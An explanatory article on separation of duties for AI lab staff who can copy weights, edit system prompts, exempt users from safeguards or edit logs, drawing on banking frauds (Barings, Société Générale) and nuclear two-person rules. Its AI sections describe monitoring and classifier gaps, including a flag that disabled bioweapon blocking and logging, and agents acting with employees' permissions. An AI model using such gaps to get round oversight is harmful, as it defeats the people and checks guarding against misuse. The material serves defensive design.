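# Separation of duties for AI lab staff with privileged access to models and deployed systems

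## What separation of duties is, and who holds privileged access at an AI lab

Separation of duties is the practice of dividing a task so that no one person can both carry out and conceal a harmful act. It is most familiar in payments, where one employee approves a supplier's invoice, a second sends the money, and a third reconciles the account by checking the bank's records against the firm's books. An employee who did all three jobs could invent a supplier, pay it and mark the payment as genuine, and nobody else would have a reason to look. When the jobs are split, a thief needs an accomplice or an inattentive colleague.

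At frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, some staff hold privileged access, meaning permission to read, change or switch off things that ordinary staff cannot. One engineer may be able to copy a finished model, while another may be able to rewrite the instructions of a system that millions of people use, or turn off the filter that keeps it from helping with a biological weapon. A lab cannot function without such people, and most of them are presumably honest and careful. Separating their duties means that the lab's safety does not depend on all of them being honest and careful all the time.

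### The basic terms

*Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office's (GAO's) rules for federal agencies, calls for separating authority, custody and accounting. In the payment example, the approver has authority, the sender has custody of the money, and the person who reconciles does the accounting.

An organisation can enforce separation of duties in two ways, according to *SoD*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It can declare two roles incompatible, so that nobody holds both, or it can let one person hold both roles and have the computer check, at the moment of use, that a different person is taking the next step. Two-party approval takes the second approach. An action goes ahead only when a second authorised person agrees, who can be anyone else on the authorised list. Weapons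 custodians, who also require both people to be present, call this the two-person rule. NIST's catalogue of security controls, reprinted in G5 Cyber Security's *NIST SP 800-53*, adds that organisations should consider rotating the approvers to make collusion harder.

Least privilege is the principle that each person and program should have only the access their job requires. It limits how much any one person can do, while separation of duties prevents one person from combining certain powers. A lab needs both, because requiring two people to approve an action offers little protection if four hundred people can each give the second approval.

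A compensating control is a substitute check used where an organization cannot split duties, usually because the team is too small. NIST's *compensating controls* sets the standard at "equivalent or comparable protection". The substitute is often closer monitoring. For cases where one person performs every role, Missouri Office of Administration's *CC Separation of Duties* gives tighter personnel security and more auditing as examples. Whether monitoring gives comparable protection depends on the act. GAO distinguishes preventive controls, which stop an event, from detective controls, which find it afterwards, and notes that the value of a detective control depends on how quickly someone can correct the problem. A bank can sometimes recall a bad payment, but a lab cannot recall a stolen model, so reviewing on Monday what an engineer copied on Friday is a poor substitute for having a second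 person approve the copying beforehand.

### How the idea reached computing

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, two computer scientists at MIT, gave the idea its standard form for computers in 1975. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles, which Levchenko (2017) reproduced in *CSE 127*, a university course in computer security. One of the eight is separation of privilege. A mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs a single key, because the owner can keep the keys in different places and make different people, programs or organisations responsible for them, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to get in. Their examples were the bank safe-deposit box and the nuclear weapon that fires only when two people give the correct command. They credited Roger Needham with pointing out in 1973 that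 the idea mattered for computers.

Two more of the eight principles apply directly to exemptions. Under complete mediation, the system checks every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when engineers most like to bypass the checks. Under fail-safe defaults, nobody has access until someone grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that a designer's mistake in a system that grants permission usually locks out somebody who should get in, and that person complains. A mistake in a system that lists exclusions instead lets in somebody who should stay out, and nobody notices in normal use.

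Twelve years later, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst and Whinney compared military and commercial security in a paper. Military designers had concentrated on secrecy, meaning who may read a file. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses care more about integrity, meaning whether the records are right and who can change them. They based commercial integrity on separation of duty and the well-formed transaction, under which staff can alter data only through procedures that keep it consistent, as double-entry bookkeeping does. In October 1987 a workshop met in response to the paper, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. An AI lab has to protect both secrecy and integrity, since a thief could copy a model and an employee could quietly alter one.

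### Which harms it addresses

Separation of duties helps prevent theft, sabotage and concealment, because two people are much less likely to conspire than one is to misbehave alone. It also helps prevent honest errors, since a second person may spot a mistyped command before it runs. As a rough illustration of the effect on theft, if fifty engineers can each copy a model, and each independently has a one in a thousand chance of being willing to steal it, the chance that at least one is willing is about 5 per cent. The chance that at least two are willing is about 0.12 per cent, and they would still have to find each other.

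The numbers are invented, and the argument depends on the two checks being independent. If one engineer can bribe or bully another, or if the second approver clicks "yes" without reading, most of the fortyfold gain disappears. Engineers use the term "common cause" for a single event or influence that defeats two supposedly independent checks at once. GAO says that segregating duties makes it harder for managers to override controls but "cannot absolutely prevent it", because people can collude.

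Separation of duties does not prevent a wrong decision that everyone agrees with. If a lab's researchers, safety team and executives all wrongly believe that a model is safe to use, requiring more signatures only adds people who hold the same belief.

### What there is to guard

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own machines without the protections its developer places around it, as Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains. Much of a model's safety can lie in those protections rather than in the weights. For example, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have identical weights, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), but Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only, while Fable 5 comes with broader blocking classifiers.

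A blocking classifier is a separate model that screens requests and answers in real time and stops the dangerous ones. At Anthropic, it covers what the company calls "a narrow class of harmful information".

A system prompt is a short text that the operator places ahead of every user's request to define the model's role. Anyone who can edit it can change the behaviour of the whole product in minutes. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) cites the case of Grok 3, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which was at one point instructed to ignore sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer seemingly confirmed this.

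Usage monitoring means examining what people and programs do with a model, often afterward. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report has separate headings for automatic offline monitoring of its coding tool, monitoring of proposed code changes, security monitoring, and informal monitoring, where colleagues notice something odd. The company has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents, but rud.is reports that this monitoring still misses some employees and some use on sensitive computing clusters.

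Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it. For example, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that appears more powerful than Mythos and that Anthropic does not plan to release. Internal use of such a model carries its own risks because only employees and their programs use it, and only the company's internal controls apply.

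### The powers a lab must divide

Labs publish little about which staff can do what, so the following table lists the likely holders of privileged access, based on how large software companies organise the same work.

| Power | Typical holder | Worst act possible alone |
|---|---|---|
| Copying weights | Engineers who run the training and serving clusters; some researchers | Give a complete model to a criminal group or a foreign state, with no way of getting it back |
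| Changing a live prompt or model | Product and deployment engineers, including whoever is on call | Turn a system that millions use to one person's ends |
| Exempting someone from a safeguard | Safeguards staff; administrators of internal tools | Give a would-be weapon-maker a model that answers |
| Editing or disabling logs | Administrators of logging and security systems | Erase the evidence of any other act in this table |
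| Approving internal use | Senior executives and research leads | Set a model that nobody has properly tested to work on the lab's own code and security |

Control over logs deserves the most suspicion, although it does no harm on its own. Separation of duties is meant to stop one person from both doing harm and hiding it, and whoever controls the logs can hide it. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* gives NIST's rule that staff who administer access should not also administer audit functions. In 2023 Anthropic urged the industry to require two signatures to copy weights, and it now applies this measure itself. The measure gives a lab less protection than it appears to if one of the two signatories can edit the record of the copying.

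Reducing the number of people with privileged access can also weaken oversight. Stix and colleagues consider three groups that might have access to an internal model: the whole company, selected teams, or a handful of people such as the leadership. Restricting access to a team reduces the number of people who could misuse the model, but also the number who know what it can do and what others are using it for. If only a handful of leaders have access and they are bound by strict confidentiality, there may be almost no oversight left. A lab that pursues least privilege without a separate check on the few people who keep access can therefore concentrate power in their hands.

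### Agents that act with an employee's permissions

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, running commands and editing files. When an employee starts one, it usually works through the employee's login, and the computer treats whatever it does as the employee's own action. This is because a system grants permissions to what Saltzer and Schroeder call a principal, the "unit of accountability", and a program that someone launches isn't a principal unless an administrator creates one for it. Using the employee's permissions takes no effort, whereas creating a separate principal takes time because someone has to decide what access the agent needs, and an agent with too little access keeps stopping to ask.

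Giving an agent all of its owner's permissions conflicts with least privilege. Open Security Architecture's *AC-06 Least Privilege*, which preserves older NIST wording, already applies the principle to "processes acting on behalf of users". An agent fixing a test does not need its owner's permission to read model weights. Shared permissions also make actions harder to trace, because if a log shows only the employee's name, a reviewer cannot tell whether the employee or the agent gave the command.

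AI agents can also weaken two-party approval. An employee who approves a change that their own agent wrote is still one party, and two agents running the same model may miss the same problem for the same reason. Stix and colleagues described review by a human engineer as the best practice for AI-written code in 2025, but warned that there might be too much code for reviewers to keep up with. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI, now writes a large majority of the code that the company merges into its production systems. Anthropic has said that it is building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

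### Five kinds of exemption

An exemption is any arrangement that frees a person, an account or a stream of traffic from a control that applies to others. How an exemption comes about determines whether anybody knows it exists.

A standing exemption belongs to a role or account and has no end date. A typical example is an administrator's account that the monitoring software has always skipped. Anthropic's offline monitoring leaves out some employees, and whatever the reason, these gaps have the same effect as a standing exemption until the company closes them.

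An approved temporary exception has a named holder, a purpose and an expiry date, and somebody with authority has agreed to it. Anthropic lets some manually vetted users reach models without the classifiers' restrictions, which may be the only way for a legitimate researcher to do the work. If nobody sets or enforces an expiry date, the exception becomes a standing exemption.

Emergency access, or break-glass access, lets staff bypass normal approval in a crisis, and someone reviews its use afterwards. An engineer who finds at night that a live model is giving out dangerous instructions should not have to wait for a colleague to wake up. In its text on dual authorisation, NIST tells organisations to weigh the risk of requiring two people when safety calls for an immediate response.

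A scope exclusion is a statement in a policy that the policy does not promise to defend against a certain class of people or threats. Anthropic's stricter security measures of May 2025, for example, aimed to protect weights against non-state attackers but did not promise protection against governments. Every control may still apply to the excluded group, but the lab has not promised that the controls will stop them, and a reader who sees only the list of controls will not know that. A policy can exclude insiders in the same way. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's 2026 policy instead recommends that the industry protect against insiders, up to and including the chief executive.

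A setting can exempt people from safeguards without anyone deciding to exempt them. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where outside contractors rate and test its models. This affected roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's coverage of the company's August 2026 Risk Report. A flag meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so reviewers would not have seen dangerous requests either. When Anthropic later searched the transcripts, it found no clearly concerning misuse.

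This is the failure that Saltzer and Schroeder described, in which a rule meant to keep people out lets them in, and nobody notices because everything appears to work. Requiring a second approver for exemptions would have caught it only if someone had first recognised the flag as an exemption. In its February 2026 risk report, written while the gap was open, Anthropic had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. The company now thinks it more likely that it has other, similar gaps that it does not know about.

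## Dividing a task among several people: how banks do it

In a well-run bank, at least four people handle a large payment. One authorises it, another has custody of the money and sends it, a third records it in the books, and a fourth reconciles the books with evidence from outside the bank. This is GAO's division into authority, custody and accounting, with accounting split between two people because bookkeepers who check their own entries tend to approve them. The US Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996), written for the banks it supervises, lists much the same people: those who execute transactions, those who sign, those who have access to the books, and traders or wire-transfer staff who also do reconciliations.

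### Four duties and the pairs that must stay apart

Suppose the bank owes a supplier $40,000 for computers. The authoriser checks the invoice against the order and the goods received, then approves the payment, but cannot move money. The custodian can move money, but only the approved amount to the approved account. The recorder enters the payment in the ledger from the approval and the payment confirmation. At the end of the month, the reconciler gets a statement directly from the institution that holds the money, rather than through the custodian, and matches each line with the ledger. If any one of them makes an error or cheats, the result will not match a record that someone else holds.

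Two duties in the same hands can remove that mismatch. There are six possible pairs.

| Duties held by one person | What that person could do |
|---|---|
| Authorisation and custody | Approve a payment to a supplier that does not exist, and send it |
| Custody and recording | Take money and enter it in the books as an ordinary expense |
| Custody and reconciliation | Take money and report that the balance agrees |
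| Recording and reconciliation | Falsify an entry, for themselves or for a friend, and mark it as checked |
| Authorisation and recording | Approve an improper payment and book it where nobody will look |
| Authorisation and reconciliation | Approve an improper payment and keep quiet about it at the end of the month |

No one should ever hold both duties in any of the first five pairs. Combining the last pair is also undesirable, but other people still have to send the money and record where it went, so the books still show the payment for what it was. If an office is so short of staff that it must combine two duties, combining that pair does the least damage.

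### Front, middle and back office

Trading firms assign the same duties to departments. The front office makes the trades. According to *Not Just One Man*, a case study of the collapse of Barings bank, the back office records, confirms and settles the trades, and reconciles them with the details that the bank's trading partners send. To confirm a trade, the back office asks the trading partner whether it took place and at what price. This check should expose an invented trade, because no partner will confirm it.

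The middle office sits between the two. At the French bank Société Générale, its staff recorded trades for the traders and also made the first checks on their earnings and the size of their positions. They belonged to a separate operations division and did not report to the traders. But they both helped and checked traders every day, often the same trader, so they were less independent than an organisation chart would suggest.

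Banks also need to divide duties within the back office. Traders work in a different department from the people who handle custody, recording and reconciliation, but if one back-office employee held all three of those duties, that person could steal without a trader's help.

### Writing the rule into software

In most business software, an administrator attaches permissions to a role, such as payment approver, and then assigns employees to it. NIST describes two ways to enforce separation of duties between roles, called static and dynamic separation. Static separation prevents anyone from holding two conflicting roles. Dynamic separation lets a person hold both roles but not use both on the same transaction, so the system must record who did what to each payment and refuse the second step to whoever took the first.

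Static separation is easier to run, because the computer only has to check a list when somebody joins a role. Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, thought it too rigid for real organisations, where people often have good reasons to act in both roles. They preferred rules based on history, under which an employee might prepare one cheque and approve another but could never carry a single cheque through every step. Such rules can also fix the order of the steps, so that nobody can approve a cheque before it has been prepared.

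Suppliers and standards also use "dynamic" for a weaker rule, that nobody may have both roles active at the same time. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri (2007), in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, pointed out that this rule does not separate duties. An employee can log in under one role, do half the task, log out, then log in under the other role and finish it. Static separation has a similar gap over time. In their example, Bob orders goods, then changes jobs, losing the permission to order and gaining the permission to authorise payments. He can now authorise payment for his own order, although he never held both permissions at once. A record of who took each step on each order closes both gaps.

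The software also needs a record of which accounts belong to the same person. Simon and Zurko noted that a system cannot determine this by itself, so administrators have to check it by other means. A program that only compares account names will also count an employee and that employee's AI agent as two parties if the agent has its own login.

Even perfect role exclusions do not guarantee that a task needs a given number of people, because they restrict what one person may hold, while the aim concerns what several people hold together. Li and colleagues define that aim as a static policy with a threshold *k*. If a task requires *n* permissions (1 < *k* ≤ *n*), the policy holds when no group of *k* − 1 users has all *n* between them. Whether a set of role exclusions achieves this depends on which permissions each role contains. In the extreme case, one role contains every permission, so a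 person with that role can complete the task alone whatever the rules about combining roles.

### Four roles and three employees

For example, a small payments team might have three employees (Ana, Ben and Chloe) and four roles (Approver, Payer, Bookkeeper and Reconciler). Each role carries the one permission its name suggests. The firm wants *k* = 3, meaning that no two employees should hold all four permissions between them.

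The example starts with two exclusions that look sensible: nobody may be both Approver and Payer, and nobody may be both Bookkeeper and Reconciler. An administrator then makes Ana the Approver and Bookkeeper, and Ben the Payer and Reconciler. This breaks neither rule, but Ana and Ben can now approve, send, record and check any payment without involving Chloe.

Now suppose the firm adopts all five exclusions from the table above. Payer, Bookkeeper and Reconciler each exclude the other two, so they must go to three different people. Of those three, only the Reconciler can also be the Approver. Ana therefore approves and reconciles, Ben pays and Chloe keeps the books. The policy holds because Ana and Ben cannot make entries, Ana and Chloe cannot send money, and Ben and Chloe cannot approve or reconcile.

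Some months later, payments keep failing overnight, so an engineer gives the Bookkeeper role permission to send money, which lets Chloe retry them. This triggers no alarm because Chloe still has only one role. But she can now both send payments and record them, which the firm meant to forbid, and she and Ana together hold all four permissions. Although the rules and staff are the same, the threshold has dropped from three people to two.

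Li and colleagues proved that testing whether a set of exclusions guarantees a policy is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. This is true even when the exclusions cover only pairs of roles and the policy requires only two people. Checking the employees directly is much easier as long as *k* is small. For *k* = 2, the computer checks whether any one employee has all the permissions the task needs. For *k* = 3, it also checks whether any pair has them all between them, and 200 employees make only 19,900 pairs. Someone designing a regime should run this check after every change to roles or staff, and should rely on it rather than on the exclusions.

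### Barings, 1992 to 1995

Barings, a London merchant bank, collapsed on 26 February 1995. The Board of Banking Supervision published its official inquiry, *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), that July. According to the summary in the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), Nick Leeson, the head of a Singapore subsidiary, had traded without authority for two and a half years. He lost £827 million, or £927 million including the cost of closing his positions. The group had about £350 million of recorded capital.

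Leeson was authorised to exploit small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges by buying a contract on one and selling its equivalent on the other, which carries little risk. In fact he was betting on which way prices would move and putting the losses in an account numbered 88888. He could do this for so long because he held all four duties. As head trader he made the trades. As general manager he signed the cheques, ran the back office that recorded the trades, and signed off the reconciliations with the exchange and the bank.

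*Not Just One Man* describes how Leeson traded between account 88888 and Barings' legitimate accounts. He then told the settlement staff, who worked for him, to alter the prices in the books so that the legitimate accounts showed a profit and account 88888 took the loss. In July 1992 he had also asked a systems consultant to drop the account from the daily reports to London.

Barings did not separate its front and back office, even after its internal auditors reported the problem. In August 1994 they called Leeson's dual role "an excessive concentration of powers" and warned that he could override the controls. They recommended that he stop supervising the back office, signing cheques and signing off reconciliations. Simon Jones, the regional operations manager, told them that Leeson would do so "with immediate effect". Leeson gave up none of these duties, and no senior manager in London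 checked.

Jones later told a court that the chief executive had ordered him to concentrate on problems at another office, according to The Independent's *I should have stopped Leeson, admits Barings director*. The Independent also reported that the auditors had written that the subsidiary's profits would erode faster if Leeson left for a competitor. This may have discouraged people from confronting him.

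At the end of 1994, at least four months after the audit, the hidden losses stood at a little over £200 million. The delay allowed them to grow by more than £600 million after New Year. The Independent reported that inspectors in Singapore concluded Barings could probably have averted the collapse until February 1995.

Barings staff in London had another chance to notice, because they were sending the money. Kenneth Clarke, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, told the House of Commons that Barings had advanced the funds without independently checking Leeson's requests or trying to reconcile them with known trades (Hansard, 1995). Managers thought they were lending clients more than £300 million, against only about £31 million of collateral. The subsidiary's external auditors, Coopers and Lybrand Singapore, had considered its controls satisfactory.

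### Société Générale, 2005 to 2008

Société Générale had the separate departments that Barings lacked in Singapore, and it lost far more. *Mission Green* (2008), a report by the bank's own inspectors, puts the loss from Jérôme Kerviel's trading at €4.9 billion. Kerviel began to hide trades in 2005 and did so on a massive scale from March 2007. When the bank uncovered the fraud in January 2008, he had a €49 billion bet on rising share indices.

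Kerviel had worked in the middle office before he became a trader, so he knew how the checks worked. He entered fictitious trades that seemed to cancel out his real ones, which made his overall risk look small. He gave many of them start dates well in the future, because by market practice nobody confirms such a trade until a few days before it starts. He cancelled each one before confirmation was due and entered another. The inspectors found 947 trades of this kind.

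The bank had no checks on cancelled or modified trades, trades with a delayed start, or positions with a very high nominal value (their size before offsetting trades). The inspectors thought such checks would probably have exposed Kerviel. The bank also put no one in charge of the desk for two and a half months after his immediate manager resigned in January 2007. In March Kerviel validated the earnings of his own main book, and by the end of that month he had built up a position of €5.5 billion.

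In one case the bank had a rule that its software did not enforce. Normally only trading assistants entered provisions, which are temporary adjustments to the value of a trader's book, but the software also allowed traders to enter them. Kerviel used provisions to hide his profits until the month-end check.

Other controls operated as designed and still failed. The desk's manager correctly checked that its net position was within its €125 million risk limit, but the fictitious trades had already distorted the net position. In April and May 2007 the middle office told two of Kerviel's more senior managers about accounting anomalies that he had explained incoherently, and neither reacted. In November the derivatives exchange Eurex wrote twice to ask about his trading. One letter mentioned purchases of 6,000 contracts, worth nearly €1.2 billion, in two hours. According to the Mail & Guardian,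 an earlier committee report had counted 75 occasions when the bank's controls did not respond adequately to alerts about him.

The inspectors found that control staff rarely broke their procedures but seldom went beyond them, which helps explain why so many alerts led to nothing. If someone queried a trade, Kerviel could cancel or change it, which removed the discrepancy and the reason to keep asking. He supported his explanations with seven forged emails. He also varied the type of fictitious trade so that the queries went to different people and fewer of them dealt with him repeatedly. Hiding the trades would have been much harder if the bank had sent every alert about one trader to the same reviewer and kept each alert open until someone outside the trading desk had explained it.

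The inspectors also found signs of collusion by a trading assistant in the middle office, who had entered almost 15 per cent of the fictitious trades. He denied any complicity, and the inspectors could not question him because of the criminal investigation. If he colluded, Kerviel had an accomplice in the department that was supposed to check him. It would be almost as worrying if the assistant entered false trades only because a trader asked him to.

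The bank produced *Mission Green* itself, so the report is weaker evidence on what managers knew. It clears Kerviel's superiors of knowing about the fraud. According to Mediapart, Kerviel insisted from the start that they knew about his excesses, which they denied. The report's list of missing checks is more reliable, since the bank had little to gain by inventing gaps in its own defences.

### Checks on people who keep too many duties

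Some employees will always hold more power than full separation of duties would allow, because only they know a system or because the office is small. US bank supervisors expect anyone in a sensitive position to be away for at least two consecutive weeks a year. The Federal Reserve reasons that most frauds and embezzlements "require the continual presence of the wrongdoer". It issued the guidance in December 1996, after what it called significant trading losses from illegal activities. BankersOnline's *Why Two Weeks?* explains that the guidance is not a law or regulation.

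Mandatory leave does little to expose misconduct unless the bank also cuts off the absent employee's remote access and colleagues refuse to carry out instructions the employee sends in. Someone else must do the employee's daily work, because a person new to the job is the most likely to question an unexplained account, such as account 88888, where Nick Leeson hid trading losses at Barings. The absence must also last long enough for all pending transactions to clear. If management exempts an employee, it must document the exemption and tell internal audit who is exempt and why.

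Kerviel's case shows both the value of the two-week leave rule and a way around it. He was reluctant to take leave. One of his managers formally raised this four times without effect, and accepted explanations that referred to his father's death. A substitute running his book for two weeks would have had to deal with the fictitious trades as they came up for confirmation. But a trader who expects to be away can give fictitious trades start dates after the absence ends, so the substitute needs to examine pending trades as well as process those that fall due.

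Required absence is also better suited to exposing offences that need upkeep, such as hidden changes that someone has to keep renewing. It would do little against an engineer who copies a model's weights in one afternoon, since the engineer then has nothing to keep concealing except the log entry.

Independent confirmation means getting the facts from somebody other than the person under review. When Coopers and Lybrand found a gap of 7.7 billion yen in the Singapore accounts in January 1995, it spent two weeks trying to get a satisfactory explanation from Leeson, according to Outlook India's *Lessons From Leeson*. Asking traders to explain their own discrepancies gives them time to prepare an answer. Asking the exchange or the supposed client directly would have given Leeson less opportunity to do that.

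Job rotation, like required absence, brings a new person to the work who sees it afresh. The Federal Reserve accepts continuous rotation as a possible substitute for required absence, particularly at smaller institutions. However, rotation also spreads knowledge of the checks, which is a risk when someone moves from the checking side to the side under review, as Kerviel did. A firm that moves someone this way should change the timing or content of the checks that person used to run. Another defence, which Simon and Zurko trace to Clark and Wilson, is to choose at random who performs each operation, so that two people who plan a fraud together cannot count on getting the same case.

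Choosing a reviewer from outside the reporting line protects the reviewer from pressure by the person under review. Barings' internal auditors had this protection, and they correctly identified the problem but could not make anyone fix it. The official inquiry concluded that top management and the audit committee must make sure the bank resolves such weaknesses quickly. A stronger arrangement would let the reviewer suspend the power involved when the deadline for fixing a weakness passes. In August 1994 that would have meant taking away Leeson's cheque-signing authority, regardless of what Jones had been told to work on.

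### The cost objection from small teams

All of this costs money and is hardest for small teams. Ana, Ben and Chloe could not cover a two-week absence among themselves. If Ben is away, neither of the others can take over as Payer without breaking an exclusion, so a fourth person has to know the job. In *Two Weeks Vacation Rules* (2003), an online discussion among bankers, one participant said that some banks cannot spare anyone for two weeks, and passed on a consultant's suggestion of one week's holiday followed by a week in training or in an unrelated part of the bank.

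Barings' managers raised this objection too when the auditors asked for an experienced person to run the Singapore back office. According to *Not Just One Man*, they replied that such a manager would not have enough to do, even with some compliance duties added. They may have been right about the workload, but someone from another office could have signed the cheques and approved the reconciliations in a few hours a week. Either task might have exposed the subsidiary's losses, which eventually exceeded the capital of the whole group.

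Comparing the cost of every control with the loss at Barings would be unfair, since most small teams have nobody like Leeson and the cost of separation recurs every year. But a firm does not have to separate every duty. The Federal Reserve tells banks to identify their high-risk areas and sensitive positions first, and to apply the absence rule there. A team of three can let one person order stationery alone and still require a second person for any large payment.

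The cost also rises as the business grows, because a firm that hires more people to do the work has to hire more people to check it. Otherwise the checkers will start accepting the first plausible answer. In the twelve months before Société Générale discovered the fraud, the volume of trades in Kerviel's division had doubled. Front-office staff had gone from 4 to 23 in two years, while the middle office was chronically short-staffed after a series of departures.

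## Requiring two vetted people: how weapons custody does it

Banks divide a payment among people who act one after another, and a month-end check may still catch an error that one of them misses. Custodians of nuclear weapons cannot rely on a later check, so they put two people in the same place at the same time, where either can stop the other partway through an act. They vet both people before letting them near a weapon.

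Insiders are the main reason for these precautions. They committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known, according to *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014), a comparison of security failures by two nuclear policy scholars. In an interview with the Stanford News Service (2017), Sagan called such betrayals "low-probability, high-consequence events". Most organisations never see one, so their managers have little experience of what works.

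### Two people in the same room

The two-person rule applies inside a no-lone zone, which the U.S. Air Force defined in 2013 as an area where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. Its *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), which sets the current conditions, requires the commander to authorise both people. Their supervisor must verify that each belongs to the reliability programme, has completed the safety training, knows the requirements of the task and has orders to perform it. Each must also be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". The training is repeated every 15 months and includes a closed-book test with a pass mark of 80 per cent.

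The ability to detect a wrong act is the condition most often missing from ordinary two-party approval. Approval software usually checks only that the second person's name is on a list. If a lab required two people to approve copying model weights, a manager who could not understand the command would satisfy the software but not the Air Force's standard.

The two people normally keep each other in view, but one may go briefly out of sight if constant observation would be unsafe or physically impossible. If three or more people are working together, one may use a lavatory inside the zone that gives no access to the weapon. A violation occurs when a lone person in the zone has had the chance to tamper with something, whether or not they touched it, so an investigator doesn't have to prove intent or find damage. Anyone who notices a violation must report it.

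The U.S. Air Force also restricts who can pair up. Two people with only interim certification cannot form a team, and the person controlling the entrance cannot count as the partner of someone inside. A visitor who lacks the qualifications needs two escorts who can both recognise a wrong act.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) still bars anyone who has seen Sigma 14 information from ever joining a team with access to a nuclear weapon. Sigma 14 is the Department of Energy's term for information about ways to set off a weapon without authority. The ban keeps people who know how to defeat the safeguards from getting the access they would need to try.

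Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Russia, worked in counterintelligence and could search the bureau's database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him. Bunn and Sagan conclude that the people who know most about an organisation's defences against insiders need especially close monitoring.

When nobody is working in a storage area, locks replace the second person. One approved method uses two padlocks on every entrance, with no individual able to open both, and motion detectors that report to a staffed post elsewhere. Custodians also use seals to reveal tampering. Only a two-person team may install the seals, and the installers may not also store or count them. This extra care is justified because an intact seal is weak evidence that nobody has tampered. Bunn and Sagan cite a study that tested 120 common types of seal and defeated every one without detection,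 in about five minutes on average.

The Air Force allows exceptions to the rule when the safety rules for a particular weapon authorise them, or when an emergency immediately threatens people or the weapon's security. Staff must report an emergency exception afterwards, and a war exercise does not count as an emergency.

Another exception covers maintenance at a missile launch control centre. Once a crew has removed all the critical components, one qualified person may watch a door alone. The entrance must then have two combination locks, and nobody may know both combinations. In one version, the person at the door knows one combination and the maintenance team knows the other. The team also closes the door with a numbered seal and checks the number with somebody off site, both when fitting the seal and when breaking it. No spare seals may stay on site, because anyone with one could open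 the door and reseal it. This is an unusually strong compensating control because it replaces the missing person with a split secret and an off-site record.

In 2013 the Air Force said the two-person rule was designed to ensure that a lone individual "cannot" perform an unauthorised act. By 2020 the stated purpose was to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such acts. The later wording is more accurate, because having two people present doesn't guarantee prevention.

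### What a coded lock adds

The two-person rule fails if both people agree to misuse a weapon, but a permissive action link still stops them from arming it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) describes the link as a device that needs a coded input before the arming circuits will work. Some weapons can also disable their own critical parts, on command or when they sense tampering. For other systems, custodians remove a critical component and store it separately until an authenticated order arrives.

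The code comes from outside the room, so the two people with the weapon would need an accomplice higher up the chain of command. The lock therefore adds a separation of duties between those who have custody of the weapon and those who can authorise its use. The manual claims only that such devices "delay" a deliberate unauthorised detonation, since people who hold a weapon for long enough may bypass the lock.

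Procedures can serve some of the same purpose. *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991) described how crews launched American land-based missiles. Even after the authorisation code arrived, four officers in two separate control centres had to decide individually to launch, and any other centre could then send a command to inhibit the launch. This let people elsewhere block the action, whereas ordinary two-party approval gives a veto only to the person the requester asks.

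As far as Abrams could establish, China had no coded locks at the time. But it kept warheads off its missiles, and a crew needed about two hours to prepare a launch. American missile submarines had no coded locks either, so a captain and several officers could physically launch missiles without higher authority. The navy relied on the number of people who would have to cooperate and on their character.

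### Vetting, watching and removing people

A reliability programme assesses the character and health of everyone who works near a weapon, both before they start and for as long as they continue. The American programme covers people who control access to weapons as well as those who handle them, so it includes guards. It should include them, because guards committed 41 per cent of the insider thefts in one database of guarded non-nuclear facilities, according to Bunn and Sagan.

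Abrams, a physician at Stanford, described the process as it stood around 1990. Candidates went through a background investigation, a security clearance, a medical evaluation, a review of their personnel file and an interview. A certifying official then admitted them to the programme and watched for problems, with help from supervisors and colleagues, who had to report concerns. The official could suspend someone while checking the facts, or remove them from nuclear duties. Grounds for removal included alcohol or drug abuse, negligence, serious criminal convictions, aberrant behaviour and poor attitude. By 1990 the official no longer needed a doctor to confirm that behaviour was disqualifying.

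Abrams compiled the Defense Department's annual figures for 1975 to 1990. A selection shows the trend.

| Year | People in the programme | Removed during the year | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1982 | 105,288 | 5,210 | 4.9% |
| 1986 | 97,693 | 2,531 | 2.6% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

Over the whole period the military removed about 66,000 people, roughly 4 per cent of those in the programme each year. Drug abuse accounted for 30 per cent of removals, aberrant traits for 20 per cent and alcohol for 11 per cent. The rest involved courts martial, poor attitude or negligence.

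A falling removal rate could mean that screening has improved or that supervisors have stopped looking for problems. Abrams found no evidence of lax monitoring and attributed most of the fall to the drug testing and "zero tolerance" policy that the military introduced in 1981. Removals for drugs dropped sharply, while removals for alcohol rose.

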